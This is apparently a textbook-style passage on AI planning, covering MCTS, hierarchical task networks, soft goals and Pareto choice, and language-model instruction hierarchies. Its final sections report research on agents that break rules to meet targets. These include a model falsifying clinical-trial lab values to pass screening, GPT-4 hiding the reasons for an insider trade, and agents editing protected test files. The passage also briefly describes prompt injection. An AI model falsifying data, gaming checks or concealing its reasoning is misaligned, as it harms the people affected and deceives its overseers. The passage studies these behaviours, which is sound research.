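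Suppose the robot is at A with 8 units left and has delivered the medicine. As before, the corridor to B is crowded one time in five, and crossing it then takes 4 units instead of 3. Delivering the linen is worth 10 points, and getting stranded away from the depot costs 30. If the robot reaches B with 5 units, it can get home, so the value from there is 0. If it reaches B with 4 units, the value is −30. The update for the state at A is:

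- Continue to B: 10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−30) = 4
- Return to D with the linen: 0

The state's value is therefore 4, and the best action is to continue. If the penalty for getting stranded were 60 points, continuing would have a value of −2 and the robot should go home.

Value iteration starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly updates every state in this way until the values settle. For this robot, one pass is enough if the planner updates the states in order from lowest charge to highest, because driving never increases the charge. But updating every state is impractical when there are 10³⁰ of them.

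### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search begins at the current state and estimates the value of actions by simulating what might follow. Each simulation has four phases:

1. **Selection:** the program follows the tree of states it has already built, choosing an action at each one, until it reaches a state with an action it has not tried.
2. **Expansion:** it tries such an action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
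3. **Simulation:** it continues from there, often with random actions, until the task ends or it reaches a depth limit.
4. **Backpropagation:** it uses the total reward to update the average for each action it chose in the tree.

The method's success depends on how it selects actions. If it always chose the action with the best average so far, one unlucky simulation could make it abandon a good action. If it tried all actions equally, it would waste time on bad ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed UCT, which chooses the action with the highest value of

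Q(s, a) + 2C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the action's average reward so far, N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions the program has seldom tried, and the constant C controls how much it explores.

Suppose the program has run ten simulations from the state at A. Rewards are rescaled so that delivering the linen and getting home scores 1, getting stranded at B scores 0, and going straight home scores 0.67. The program has tried continuing to B eight times, with an average of 0.75, and going home twice, with an average of 0.67. With C = 1/√2, the bonuses are 0.76 and 1.52, giving totals of 1.51 and 2.18. UCT therefore tries going home next, although that option has the lower average. As the number of trials grows, the bonuses shrink and the averages matter more.

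Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong action at the root approaches zero as the number of simulations increases. In their tests on artificial games, the number of simulations UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves in each position and D is the length of the game. The full game tree grows as B^D. A version that chose its moves at random levelled off at a significant error rate.

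In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for an agent that has to decide what to do next. One reason is that its formula comes from a gambling problem in which every play of a bad machine loses money. A simulated failure uses only computing time, so the agent can explore more, provided that its final choice is good.

A search with a depth limit can also miss a problem just beyond that limit. Suppose again that the stretch from A to B always takes 4 units, and that the planner looks only two drives ahead and counts deliveries. It gives D-A-B a perfect score because both items arrive, but misses that the robot can't make the third drive, which is the trip home. Looking further ahead would reveal this, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra drive. The planner could instead judge the last state better, for example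 by subtracting points when the battery is too low for the trip home, but someone has to know in advance that this matters.

More search doesn't correct an error in the model, whether a designer wrote the model or the agent learned it. A* proves that 12 units is the minimum only for the distances it was given, and UCT approaches the best action only for the probabilities in its simulator. If the corridor is actually crowded half the time, continuing from A to B is worth 10 − 15 = −5 points, and the robot should go home. But if the simulator makes the corridor crowded one time in five, UCT will still choose to continue, and running a million simulations instead of a thousand will only make its estimate of 4 points more precise.

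## How larger goals are broken into smaller ones

A planner facing a long task can first choose a few intermediate goals, then treat getting from each goal to the next as a separate, short planning problem. It can split those problems again in the same way, so a hierarchy of goals can define all the problems the planner has to solve.

Breaking a goal into smaller ones can greatly reduce the number of action sequences a planner has to consider. If a plan needs 27 actions and the agent has two to choose from at each step, there are about 134 million possible sequences. If the planner instead finds an outline of three steps, expands each into three, and expands each of those nine into three, it solves 13 small problems with eight possible sequences each, or 104 sequences in all. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that the search can fall from exponential to linear in the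 length of the plan. But Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, point out that such results assume that the planner can fill in every outline and that the small problems don't interfere with one another.

The hospital robot's two subgoals interfere because both deliveries draw on the same battery, which has 12 units of charge. If the robot plans each delivery as a separate trip from the depot and back, the trips use 8 and 10 units, or 18 in total. A joint trip uses only 12, because a 3-unit drive from A to B replaces the 9 units of driving back to the depot and out again. Improving the separate plans wouldn't help, since each already uses the least charge possible for its own delivery. The Sussman anomaly involves a different kind of interference, in which work on one subgoal undoes another.

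### Hierarchical task networks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from tasks to carry out. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, distinguish primitive tasks, which correspond to STRIPS actions, from compound tasks, which the agent can't execute directly. A method describes one way to carry out a compound task. It lists subtasks, along with constraints on their order and on what must be true before, after or between them. For the robot's shift, a designer might write these methods:

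| Compound task | Method | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve both wards | Separate trips | Both items on board | Round trip to A; round trip to B |
| Serve both wards | Joint trip | Both items on board | Drive to A; unload medicine; drive to B; unload linen; drive to D |
| Round trip to a ward | Direct | Robot at D | Drive to the ward; unload its item; drive to D |

Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, describe a standard procedure called progression. The planner picks any task that doesn't have to wait for another. If the task is primitive, the planner checks its preconditions and updates the predicted state. If it is compound, the planner replaces it with the subtasks of one of its methods. With the methods above, this could go as follows:

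1. The planner replaces "serve both wards" with the two round trips.
2. It replaces the round trip to A with a drive, an unloading and a drive home. These reduce the predicted charge from 12 to 4.
3. It replaces the round trip to B in the same way, but the first drive needs 5 units.
4. It backtracks to the last choice that had an alternative. A round trip has only one method, so the planner returns to "serve both wards", resets the predicted charge to 12 and tries the joint trip.
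5. All five actions are applicable and no tasks remain, so it has a plan.

The robot hasn't moved yet, so the false start has cost only computing time.

If the designer had left out the joint trip, the planner would have found no plan, even though A* finds one using the same actions. An HTN planner can return only plans that its methods produce. The designer could also have solved the problem by dividing the work better. Returning to the depot is a requirement of the whole shift, so it could be a separate final task instead of part of the delivery method. Each delivery would then start from wherever the robot was, and the 12-unit route would need no special method.

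Designers often want control over which plans are acceptable. Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be in New York but has no driving licence. A STRIPS planner might suggest learning to drive. The designer of a hierarchical task network (HTN) can rule this out by making a licence a precondition of the driving method. Compound tasks can also describe activities that a final state doesn't capture. A round trip to New York ends where it began, and building a house is a different task from buying one, though both end with having a house.

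### The limits of HTN planning

Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence for unrestricted HTN planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether it has a plan. This holds even if each method has at most two subtasks, in a fixed order. A program that tries longer and longer decompositions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

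STRIPS planning is hard, but a program can always determine whether a plan exists. There are finitely many states, and if a plan visits the same state twice, the planner can remove the steps between the two visits. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner can't always remove those steps, because they may be part of a task the plan has to include.

The proof relies on compound tasks that can contain themselves, which let methods work like the rules of a grammar that generates strings of letters. Erol and colleagues run the tasks for two grammars side by side. Whenever the first produces a letter, the second has to match it before the first can continue. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars can generate a string in common, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

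Some restrictions make the problem decidable. One is that no task can contain itself, even indirectly, so every decomposition ends within a fixed depth. The robot's methods meet this restriction. Another is that all tasks must be in a strict order, which prevents the planner from interleaving the steps of different tasks. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that the problem also becomes decidable if the planner may add tasks freely, but the designer then loses some control over the plan.

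The restrictions that make planning with task networks decidable aren't always obvious. Tang and Bercher examined problems in which every task network has at most one compound task, which comes last. Deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, as in STRIPS planning. It stays PSPACE-complete if the initial network is unrestricted, or if some methods put the compound task first instead of last, but the two changes together make it undecidable.

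### Hierarchical goal networks

HTN planners also depend heavily on their methods being correct. In 2000 the organisers of the International Planning Competition disqualified the HTN planner SHOP because its developers had written one of the domains incorrectly. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013) recall this case in *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* and propose methods that break goals into subgoals instead of tasks into subtasks.

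Every node in a hierarchical goal network is a condition on the state of the world. This condition and the current state together form a complete planning problem, which any ordinary planner can work on. "Medicine at A" is such a condition, but "make a round trip" isn't, because it doesn't specify a state to reach.

Their first planner, GDP, picks a goal that doesn't have to wait for another. If the goal already holds, GDP removes it; otherwise, it applies an action or method that contributes to the goal. For example, if a nurse has already taken the medicine to ward A, GDP removes that goal, whereas an HTN designer may have to write a separate method for this case. Over five test domains, the descriptions for GDP came to 1,120 symbols, compared with 2,138 for SHOP2, SHOP's successor. GDP's description was longer in one domain, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

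A second planner, GoDeL, can work with incomplete methods or none at all. When its methods fail, it looks for landmarks that those methods could help it reach, and if that fails too, it tries individual actions. In a domain that combines transport with stacking, GoDeL solved problems with up to 80 packages when it had all the methods and up to 32 when it had only one. LAMA, which uses no methods, solved problems with up to 16.

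Goal networks alone don't prevent the robot's mistake. The planner starts the plan for each subgoal where the previous one ended. If a method's subgoals are "medicine at A and robot at D" followed by "linen at B and robot at D", the planner produces the two trips that total 18 units. GoDeL could find the joint route by trying individual actions, but GDP would depend on the designer to supply a better method.

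### Recipes and options

The Procedural Reasoning System, which researchers at SRI International developed in the 1980s, uses stored procedures so that an agent can act before it has worked out the whole hierarchy of subgoals. One application, a simulated system for monitoring faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, used more than 100 of these procedures. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) tested the system on a robot called Flakey, which began acting on incomplete plans and could change its goals as the situation changed.

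In AgentSpeak, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents, a recipe can post subgoals that trigger other recipes. The lecture slides *BDI Agents and AgentSpeak(L)* give an example about concert tickets. When the agent learns of a concert by an artist it likes, it follows a recipe whose only step is to post the subgoal of booking tickets. Posting this subgoal is an event, which triggers a second recipe if the phone isn't busy. The agent then calls the venue and posts a further subgoal, choosing seats. The first recipe doesn't specify how to book, so a programmer can add a recipe for booking online without changing it.

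An HTN planner can abandon a bad decomposition before the robot acts on it, while an agent that picks recipes as events arrive has usually acted by the time it discovers the problem. After a separate trip to ward A, for instance, the robot has already used the charge it needed for ward B. But an agent that works this way doesn't waste time planning a whole day in detail when new requests may arrive every few minutes.

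Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a similar building block called an option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy the agent follows while it runs, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. The option "drive to A" might start at the depot with at least 4 units, follow a policy that steers around trolleys, and stop on arrival. If the agent has a model of where each option is likely to end and what reward it brings on the way, it can plan with options as if they were single actions.

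Unlike an HTN method, an option doesn't need a list of subtasks, because the agent can learn the policy inside it by trial and error. But its stopping conditions should cover failure as well as success. If "drive to A" stops only at A, a robot that finds the corridor blocked may keep looking for a way through until its battery is empty. A second stopping condition, such as having just enough charge left to get home, would prevent this.

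### Outlines that don't work in detail

A planner can also create its own outline by ignoring some preconditions at first. It solves this easier problem, then inserts the missing actions between the steps it has found. If the robot's planner ignores the battery, both D-A-D-B-D and D-A-B-D are valid outlines. But the first can't become a working plan, because the planner can't insert any action that recharges the robot during the shift.

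*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines the property that the robot's outlines lack. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one. Bacchus and Yang also give conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly, but they acknowledge in their later paper that many practical hierarchies don't have it.

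A planner that outlines a plan before filling in the details may find that the outline can't be made to work and have to try another. In experiments with two planners, ABSTRIPS and AbTweak, abstraction made search more efficient only when most outlines could become working plans. In other hierarchies, it sometimes made search less efficient. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* models this by giving each outline a probability that it can be refined into a working plan. Search is especially slow at intermediate probabilities, because the planner may add several levels of detail before an outline fails. In the worst case, abstraction can make planning exponentially slower.

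Whether an outline leads to a workable plan depends largely on which details it omits. A robot can work out how to turn a door handle when it reaches the door, but the outline should account for battery charge because the robot can't make up a shortage later.

### Where web agents fail

Language-model agents that use websites often have a similar hierarchy, in which the model lists subgoals and then chooses clicks and text entries to reach each one. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested these levels separately on 104 tasks on live websites. A language model judged whether the agent had achieved each subgoal, and the agent could make one new plan if it failed repeatedly. The researchers also prepared human plans from experts' annotations to test execution without the agent's own planning.

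Even with the human plans, the main model, GPT-5 nano, completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. The experts had identified the necessary steps, so most failures probably came from carrying out the plan. Of the agent's actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go straight to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. In one case, the agent had to filter by "Safety department" but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices.

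The language model's own plans were longer than the human ones, particularly when it wrote them in ordinary English:

| Plan | Subgoals | Actions | Steps with no match in the human plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.04 | 7.08 | – |
| Language model, in PDDL | 4.39 | 8.89 | 15.4% |
| Language model, in English | 5.51 | 11.94 | 29.4% |

The PDDL plans worked almost as well as the human ones, and the benefit may have come from the notation, which encourages short and general steps. The language model wrote each plan first and then a domain description, with instructions to make the description fit the plan. Such a plan can be formally consistent even if the website works differently, so the result doesn't show that a validator caught errors in the plans.

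Replanning improved subgoal completion and task success, even though the new plans were less like those of the human experts. For plans in English, the share of the experts' steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The agent had seen more of the website by the time it replanned, which may have mattered more than following the experts' plans.

The language model that judged the subgoals agreed with the researchers in only 41 of the 50 cases they checked. If its errors were independent, it would judge all three subgoals of a typical human plan correctly only about 55% of the time. Wrongly judging a subgoal complete is especially harmful because the agent then moves on to another whose preconditions may not hold. The two other models in the study did worse with the human plans. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. All three were small, inexpensive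 models, so stronger agents may fail less often and in different places.

### Subgoals that outlive their goals

To know when to drop a subgoal, an agent needs a record of the goal that subgoal serves. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning can lose this information. When the planner replaces a compound task with its subtasks, it removes the original task from the network, and the finished plan contains only primitive actions. If a ward cancels its order, a hospital delivery robot can't tell from the list of actions alone which ones are no longer needed. A planner can avoid this by keeping the full decomposition tree, which also helps with repairing the plan.

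An outdated subgoal can stop an agent from doing useful work, as well as cause useless work. With 7 units of charge left at A, the robot should return to the depot with the linen, because it would reach B with less than the 5 units it needs to drive back. If a porter then offers to collect the robot from B, and the staff drop the requirement to return, the robot can deliver the linen. But it will still turn back if it treats the 5-unit reserve as a goal in its own right. A designer might easily make the mistake of treating it that way, because spare charge is useful for almost any goal.

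An agent can make the mistake of dropping a subgoal too early. If a robot is going to location A both to deliver medicine and to collect laundry, cancelling the delivery removes only one of its reasons to go. The agent should keep a subgoal as long as any remaining goal needs it.

Even then, it may not be safe to delete all the remaining steps. Suppose the robot has unlocked a medicine cabinet to collect an order, and the ward cancels it before the robot has taken anything out. The robot no longer needs the medicine, but it still has to lock the cabinet.

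## How an agent chooses between goals it cannot all achieve

If the hospital robot starts its shift with 10 units of charge instead of 12, it can meet any two of its three goals but not all of them. A planner that must meet every goal would correctly report that no plan exists, and neither ward would get anything. To do better, the agent needs a way to decide which goal to give up.

### Kinds of conflict

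The robot's three goals all use the same limited resource, its battery, and a bigger battery would let it meet all three. If the staff wanted the same packet of medicine to end the shift at both A and B, those goals would logically contradict each other, and one would have to change whatever the battery's size.

A plan for one goal can also undo the effects of a plan for another, as in Sussman's block puzzle. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) examines cases in which one part of a relaxed plan hinders another, and finds that some can be repaired without adding steps. For instance, the robot's relaxed plan drives to both wards from D, but the real robot can drive to B from A. A planner should look for such repairs before it gives up any goal.

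Finally, the people giving instructions may disagree. One nurse tells the robot to leave the linen in the doorway of ward B, and another to keep the doorway clear. The robot has to know whose instruction takes priority or ask the nurses to agree, because the goals alone don't settle which one to follow. The same is true when someone orders it to stop in the middle of a delivery. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give the example of a space mission control centre, where one plan has to satisfy researchers from different fields.

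### Net benefit

Planning with more goals than the agent can achieve is called oversubscription planning. Every acceptable plan must meet the hard goals. Soft goals add value, but a plan may leave them unmet. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the utility of a plan π as the value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost:

u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π), summed over the soft goals p that hold at the end of π

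Planners that maximise this quantity are called net-benefit planners. Suppose that delivering the medicine is worth 10 points, delivering the linen is worth 6, and ending the shift at the charger is worth v points. Each unit of battery used subtracts one point.

| Route | Units used | Goals met | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-A-B | 7 | Medicine, linen | 10 + 6 − 7 = 9 |
| D-A-D | 8 | Medicine, return | 10 + v − 8 = 2 + v |
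| D-B-D | 10 | Linen, return | 6 + v − 10 = v − 4 |
| Stay at D | 0 | Return | v |

D-A-D always scores more than D-B-D or staying at the depot, so the robot chooses between D-A-D, which scores 2 + v, and delivering both items, which scores 9. The scores are equal when v is 7. If v is lower, the robot delivers both items and is left stranded at ward B. If v is higher, it delivers the medicine and returns to the depot with the linen.

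A designer who sets v at 6 and one who sets it at 8 may have nearly the same opinion about stranded robots, yet their robots behave quite differently. The choice also depends on how the designer weighs battery use against deliveries. If each battery unit used took 2 points off the score instead of 1, D-A-B would score 2 and D-A-D would score v − 6. For any v above 2, the robot would do best to stay at the depot and deliver nothing.

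The designer could instead make the return a hard goal. D-A-B is then unacceptable, and with the original values the robot takes D-A-D without needing to know v. Setting v very high has the same effect only until the other values rise far enough. Suppose v is 20 and an emergency raises the value of each delivery to 25. D-A-B now scores 43 and D-A-D scores 37, so the robot takes D-A-B and is stranded, whereas a hard goal would still make it return.

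A robot that must return to its depot will sometimes deliver nothing. With a charge of 7, it can't complete either round trip, so it stays at the depot with the medicine on board, even though it would have exactly enough charge to deliver both items if it didn't have to return. This is sensible if a stranded robot would block a fire exit, but much less sensible if a porter could fetch it in ten minutes.

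### Turning soft goals into hard ones

Keyder and Geffner showed that a program can translate net-benefit planning into ordinary planning with action costs. A planner therefore doesn't need special machinery, even though the task seems to involve two problems, choosing which soft goals to achieve and finding a low-cost plan for them. With ten soft goals, there are 1,024 possible sets to choose from.

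For each soft goal p, the translation adds a new hard goal p′ and two actions that achieve it. The action collect(p) has zero cost but requires p to be true. The action forgo(p) requires p to be false and has cost u(p), the value of the goal. Every plan must therefore achieve each soft goal or incur a cost equal to its value. The planner can use these actions only after another new action, "end", which rules out any further driving or unloading. Without "end", the robot could use collect(p) for the goal of being at D before leaving the depot, then finish elsewhere.

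The cost of the extended plan π′ is the cost of the original plan plus the value of the goals it misses:

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over unmet soft goals = (total value of all soft goals) − u(π)

The total value of the soft goals is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost extended plan has the highest net benefit. With v = 5, the robot's total is 21. D-A-B costs 12, of which 7 is for driving and 5 for forgoing the return. D-A-D costs 14, of which 8 is for driving and 6 for forgoing the linen. An ordinary cost-based planner therefore chooses D-A-B, which also has the higher net benefit (9 against 7).

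Ordinary planners working on the translated problems did better than the specialised planners of the time. On 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition, the best net-benefit planner found optimal plans for 71, while an ordinary optimal planner solved 78 of the translated versions. In a second test, which didn't require optimal plans, LAMA found or matched the best plan for 97 of 110 translated problems. The best specialised planner did so for 34 of the originals.

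An earlier comparison by other researchers had favoured the specialised approach. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to a poor heuristic, which led the ordinary planner to forgo every soft goal, and to the lack of a fixed order for the collect and forgo actions. Without a fixed order, a planner may search through many versions of the same plan. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extended this kind of translation to preferences about the whole course of a plan. All these translations use the values the designer assigns, even if those values are wrong.

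### Weighted sums

PDDL3 lets a designer state soft goals as preferences and give each a penalty. For the robot, this could read:

```
(preference medicine (medicine-at A))
(preference linen (linen-at B))
(preference home (robot-at D))

(:metric minimize (+ (battery-used)
                     (* 10 (is-violated medicine))
                     (* 6 (is-violated linen))
                     (* 7 (is-violated home))))
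```

The planner minimises a weighted sum, Σ wᵢnᵢ plus any other costs, where nᵢ is the number of times the plan violates preference i and wᵢ is the penalty for each violation. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives an example with three preferences weighted 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6, so the second plan is better. With only the costs and deliveries above, this method ranks plans exactly as net benefit does, but the sum can also include fuel, time and other quantities, each with its own weight.

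How the designer words a preference can matter as much as its weight. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, the preference "every tourist visits Paris" is violated once, whether one tourist misses the city or thirty do. With a separate preference for each tourist, thirty missed visits count as thirty violations. PDDL3 also gives no credit for partly satisfying a preference, so linen that reaches the door of ward B counts the same as linen still at the depot.

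A weighted sum allows many small goals to outweigh a large one. It can also rule out every compromise. Suppose one plan scores 10 for ward A and 0 for ward B, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 4 for each. One of the first two plans will score highest whatever positive weights the designer chooses, even if the staff would prefer the compromise. The better of those two scores at least 5 times the sum of the weights, while the compromise scores only 4 times that sum.

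### Strict priorities

Gerevini and Long considered ranking preferences qualitatively before they chose to use numbers. The simplest qualitative method is a strict priority order. To compare two plans, the agent goes down the list until it finds a goal that only one plan achieves, and chooses that plan. It compares their costs only if both plans achieve the same goals.

The robot takes D-A-D if the order is medicine, return, linen, and D-A-B if linen comes before the return. This method doesn't require a value for v, but someone still has to decide the order of the return and the linen. Weights give the same ranking if each is larger than the sum of all the lower ones, such as 4, 2 and 1, and the battery cost is small enough that it only breaks ties.

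The weakness of a strict ranking is that no number of lower goals can make up for a higher one. If medicine comes first, the robot will abandon fifty linen deliveries to deliver one packet of painkillers. Uncertainty makes this worse if the agent compares probabilities in the same strict order. It will then prefer a plan with a 99.1% chance of delivering the medicine to one with a 99.0% chance, even if the second plan is far more likely to achieve everything else.

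### Leaving the choice to a person

An agent that doesn't know how its users rank their goals can still discard any plan that is dominated, meaning that another plan achieves all the same goals and at least one more. The remaining plans form a Pareto set, and *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) recommends returning all of them when the user's preferences are unknown. On a charge of 10, the robot's Pareto set contains D-A-B, D-A-D and D-B-D. D-B-D is included, even though it could never be the best plan with the values above, because a user might care more about the linen.

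It is easy to show a nurse three options, but if a robot had twenty deliveries and could make any ten of them, there would be 184,756 combinations, none of which includes all the deliveries in another. Eifler and Hoffmann therefore built a tool for exploring plans step by step. The user marks some goals as required, looks at a plan that meets them, asks why it misses other goals, and then changes which goals are required.

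*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding minimal unsolvable goal subsets. These are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller selection from the set. One way to find them is to start with all the goals and use a planner to check whether a plan can achieve them. If none can, the program removes each goal in turn and checks again.

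The robot can achieve any two of its three goals but not all three, so the only minimal conflict is {medicine, linen, return}. If the staff insist on all three, the robot can refuse and name just those goals, without mentioning an unrelated fourth goal such as sending a report at the end of the shift. In an example with a planetary rover, a user asks why the plan doesn't include taking an image. The answer is that if the rover took the image, it could collect neither the soil data nor the rock data.

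An answer of this kind covers every possible plan. Showing the user one alternative plan would be easier, but that plan might differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. However, the nurse would learn only that the three goals are incompatible, not that the battery causes the conflict. Eifler and colleagues leave such deeper explanations as an open problem.

Finding all the conflicts can also take too long, because in the worst case the number of planner calls doubles with each added goal. When a plan could use at most a quarter of the cost of achieving all the goals, the best version of the method found every minimal conflict within 30 minutes per problem for 1,026 of 1,517 test problems. When the limit was three-quarters of that cost, it did so for only 580, because the planner had many more possible plans to examine.

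*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) also describes a system that computes minimal corrections, the smallest sets of goals a user could drop to make the rest achievable. In one example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cannot do both of the last two. Dropping either one resolves the conflict. A language model translates the parent's questions and the system's answers, while a planner determines which goals conflict.

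In a test of the system, 131 people planned a much harder afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Of these, 66 talked to the language model and 65 chose questions from a fixed list. Correct information about conflicts evidently didn't make the choice easy, since after up to 15 minutes only 10 people using the language model and 9 using the list had found the best selection. The average scores were 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27, which did not differ significantly, though people found the language model more helpful.

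The experimenters had given each goal a score, so the task was to find the highest total. Eifler and Hoffmann also scored the goals in their own small study, and acknowledged that this contradicts the reason for the tool, which is that people often can't put numbers on what they want. Neither study shows how well explanations help people discover their own preferences.

### The instruction hierarchy of language models

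Language models have to resolve conflicts between instructions from several sources. An application's developer writes a system message, the user makes requests, and tools return web pages, emails or files that may also contain instructions. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources by priority, with the developer above the user and the user above tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea and explains its use in security. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them instead of the user's.

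*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines the instructions a model should follow. If I is the set of all instructions in the model's context, the active ones are

A = I \ { i : some j in I ranks above i and conflicts with i }

Suppose a developer has told the robot never to enter ward C, and a nurse asks it to take the linen to C and the medicine to A. The developer's rule cancels the linen delivery but not the medicine delivery. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject the parts of a request that conflict with such a rule and still help with the rest.

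However, the order ranks instructions by source, not by importance, so a developer's formatting preference outranks a user's urgent request if the two conflict. It also doesn't settle conflicts between two nurses of the same rank. The formula also allows a cancelled instruction to cancel others. If the ward's ordering system says to take the linen to B, the nurse's conflicting, higher-ranked request cancels that instruction even though the request has itself been cancelled, which leaves the linen with no destination. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that models learn fewer than five ranks, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more.

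A planner with a priority order applies it every time, but a language model has only a learned tendency to follow one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction appeared in. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and its internal activity indicated which message it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered only one small model and four conflicts, all about matters such as formatting and word choice, so the result may not apply to conflicts about safety.

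Models can also have priorities that nobody stated. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks whose constraints provably could not all be met. All 15 made similar trade-offs, for instance obeying prohibitions at the expense of requirements.

### Targets against rules

An agent may have to choose between meeting an assigned target and obeying a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios of this kind, called ODCV-Bench. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 eligible patients invited that day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database are eligible; the other 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0.

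The agent can't meet both demands. An honest agent would invite 30 patients and report the shortfall, but the agent can also edit the records. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided without evidence that the 25 values were probably data entry errors and replaced them with lower ones. The screening program then accepted those patients because it checked only the number in the file.

Each scenario came in two versions. In one, the user ordered the agent to reach the target. In the other, the user only described the target as desirable or important. Four language models judged each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. The rates for six of the twelve models were:

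| Model | Target as an order | Target as an incentive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.8% |

Obedience to the user explains only some of the violations. In 50 pairs of runs, a model broke a rule only when the target was an order, but in 30 pairs it did so only when the target was an incentive. The violation rate also depended on the setting. It was 66.7% of runs when models analysed data for a journal submission, but 4.5% in a technically similar task for a grant renewal.

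Newer models weren't reliably better. The rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. It fell in five of the nine model families, but none of those falls was clearly larger than chance variation.

A model with a low violation rate can still be careless. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of violations but a higher average severity score than GPT-5.5 (1.68 against 0.71), so many of its runs must have received the lower scores that cover negligence. Li and colleagues built loopholes into some scenarios, used language models as judges without human checks, and ran each model at its most predictable setting. They present the benchmark as a stress test, and its percentages don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

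Eleven models committed violations, and when the researchers later asked them to judge their own, seven recognised at least 82% as unethical. Ignorance of the rules is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a model that recognises a violation afterwards may not have considered it while acting. Li and colleagues conclude that training should make rules limit which strategies an agent considers, instead of treating them as penalties to weigh against the target. Limiting the strategies is like making the robot's return a hard goal, while using penalties is like giving the return a high v.

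*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) looks for signals that lead agents to weigh costs and benefits instead of strictly following rules. It builds on a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons.

In some experiments, an agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule, and the right response is to refuse. For example, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) forbids flights but sets a deadline the agent can meet only by flying. The paper reports that agents break rules to complete tasks, and that models with stronger reasoning do so more readily because they construct justifications. In a preliminary test, agents met fewer requirements when tasks ran past fifty steps or when tools returned errors. This evidence is weaker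 because an agent may lose track of its requirements over a long task.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on software repairs that they could pass only by editing a protected test file. The agents therefore had to choose between passing and leaving the file alone. Zhang varied what they were told, including a forged permission and reports of what other agents had done, and found that the three models resolved the conflict in different ways.

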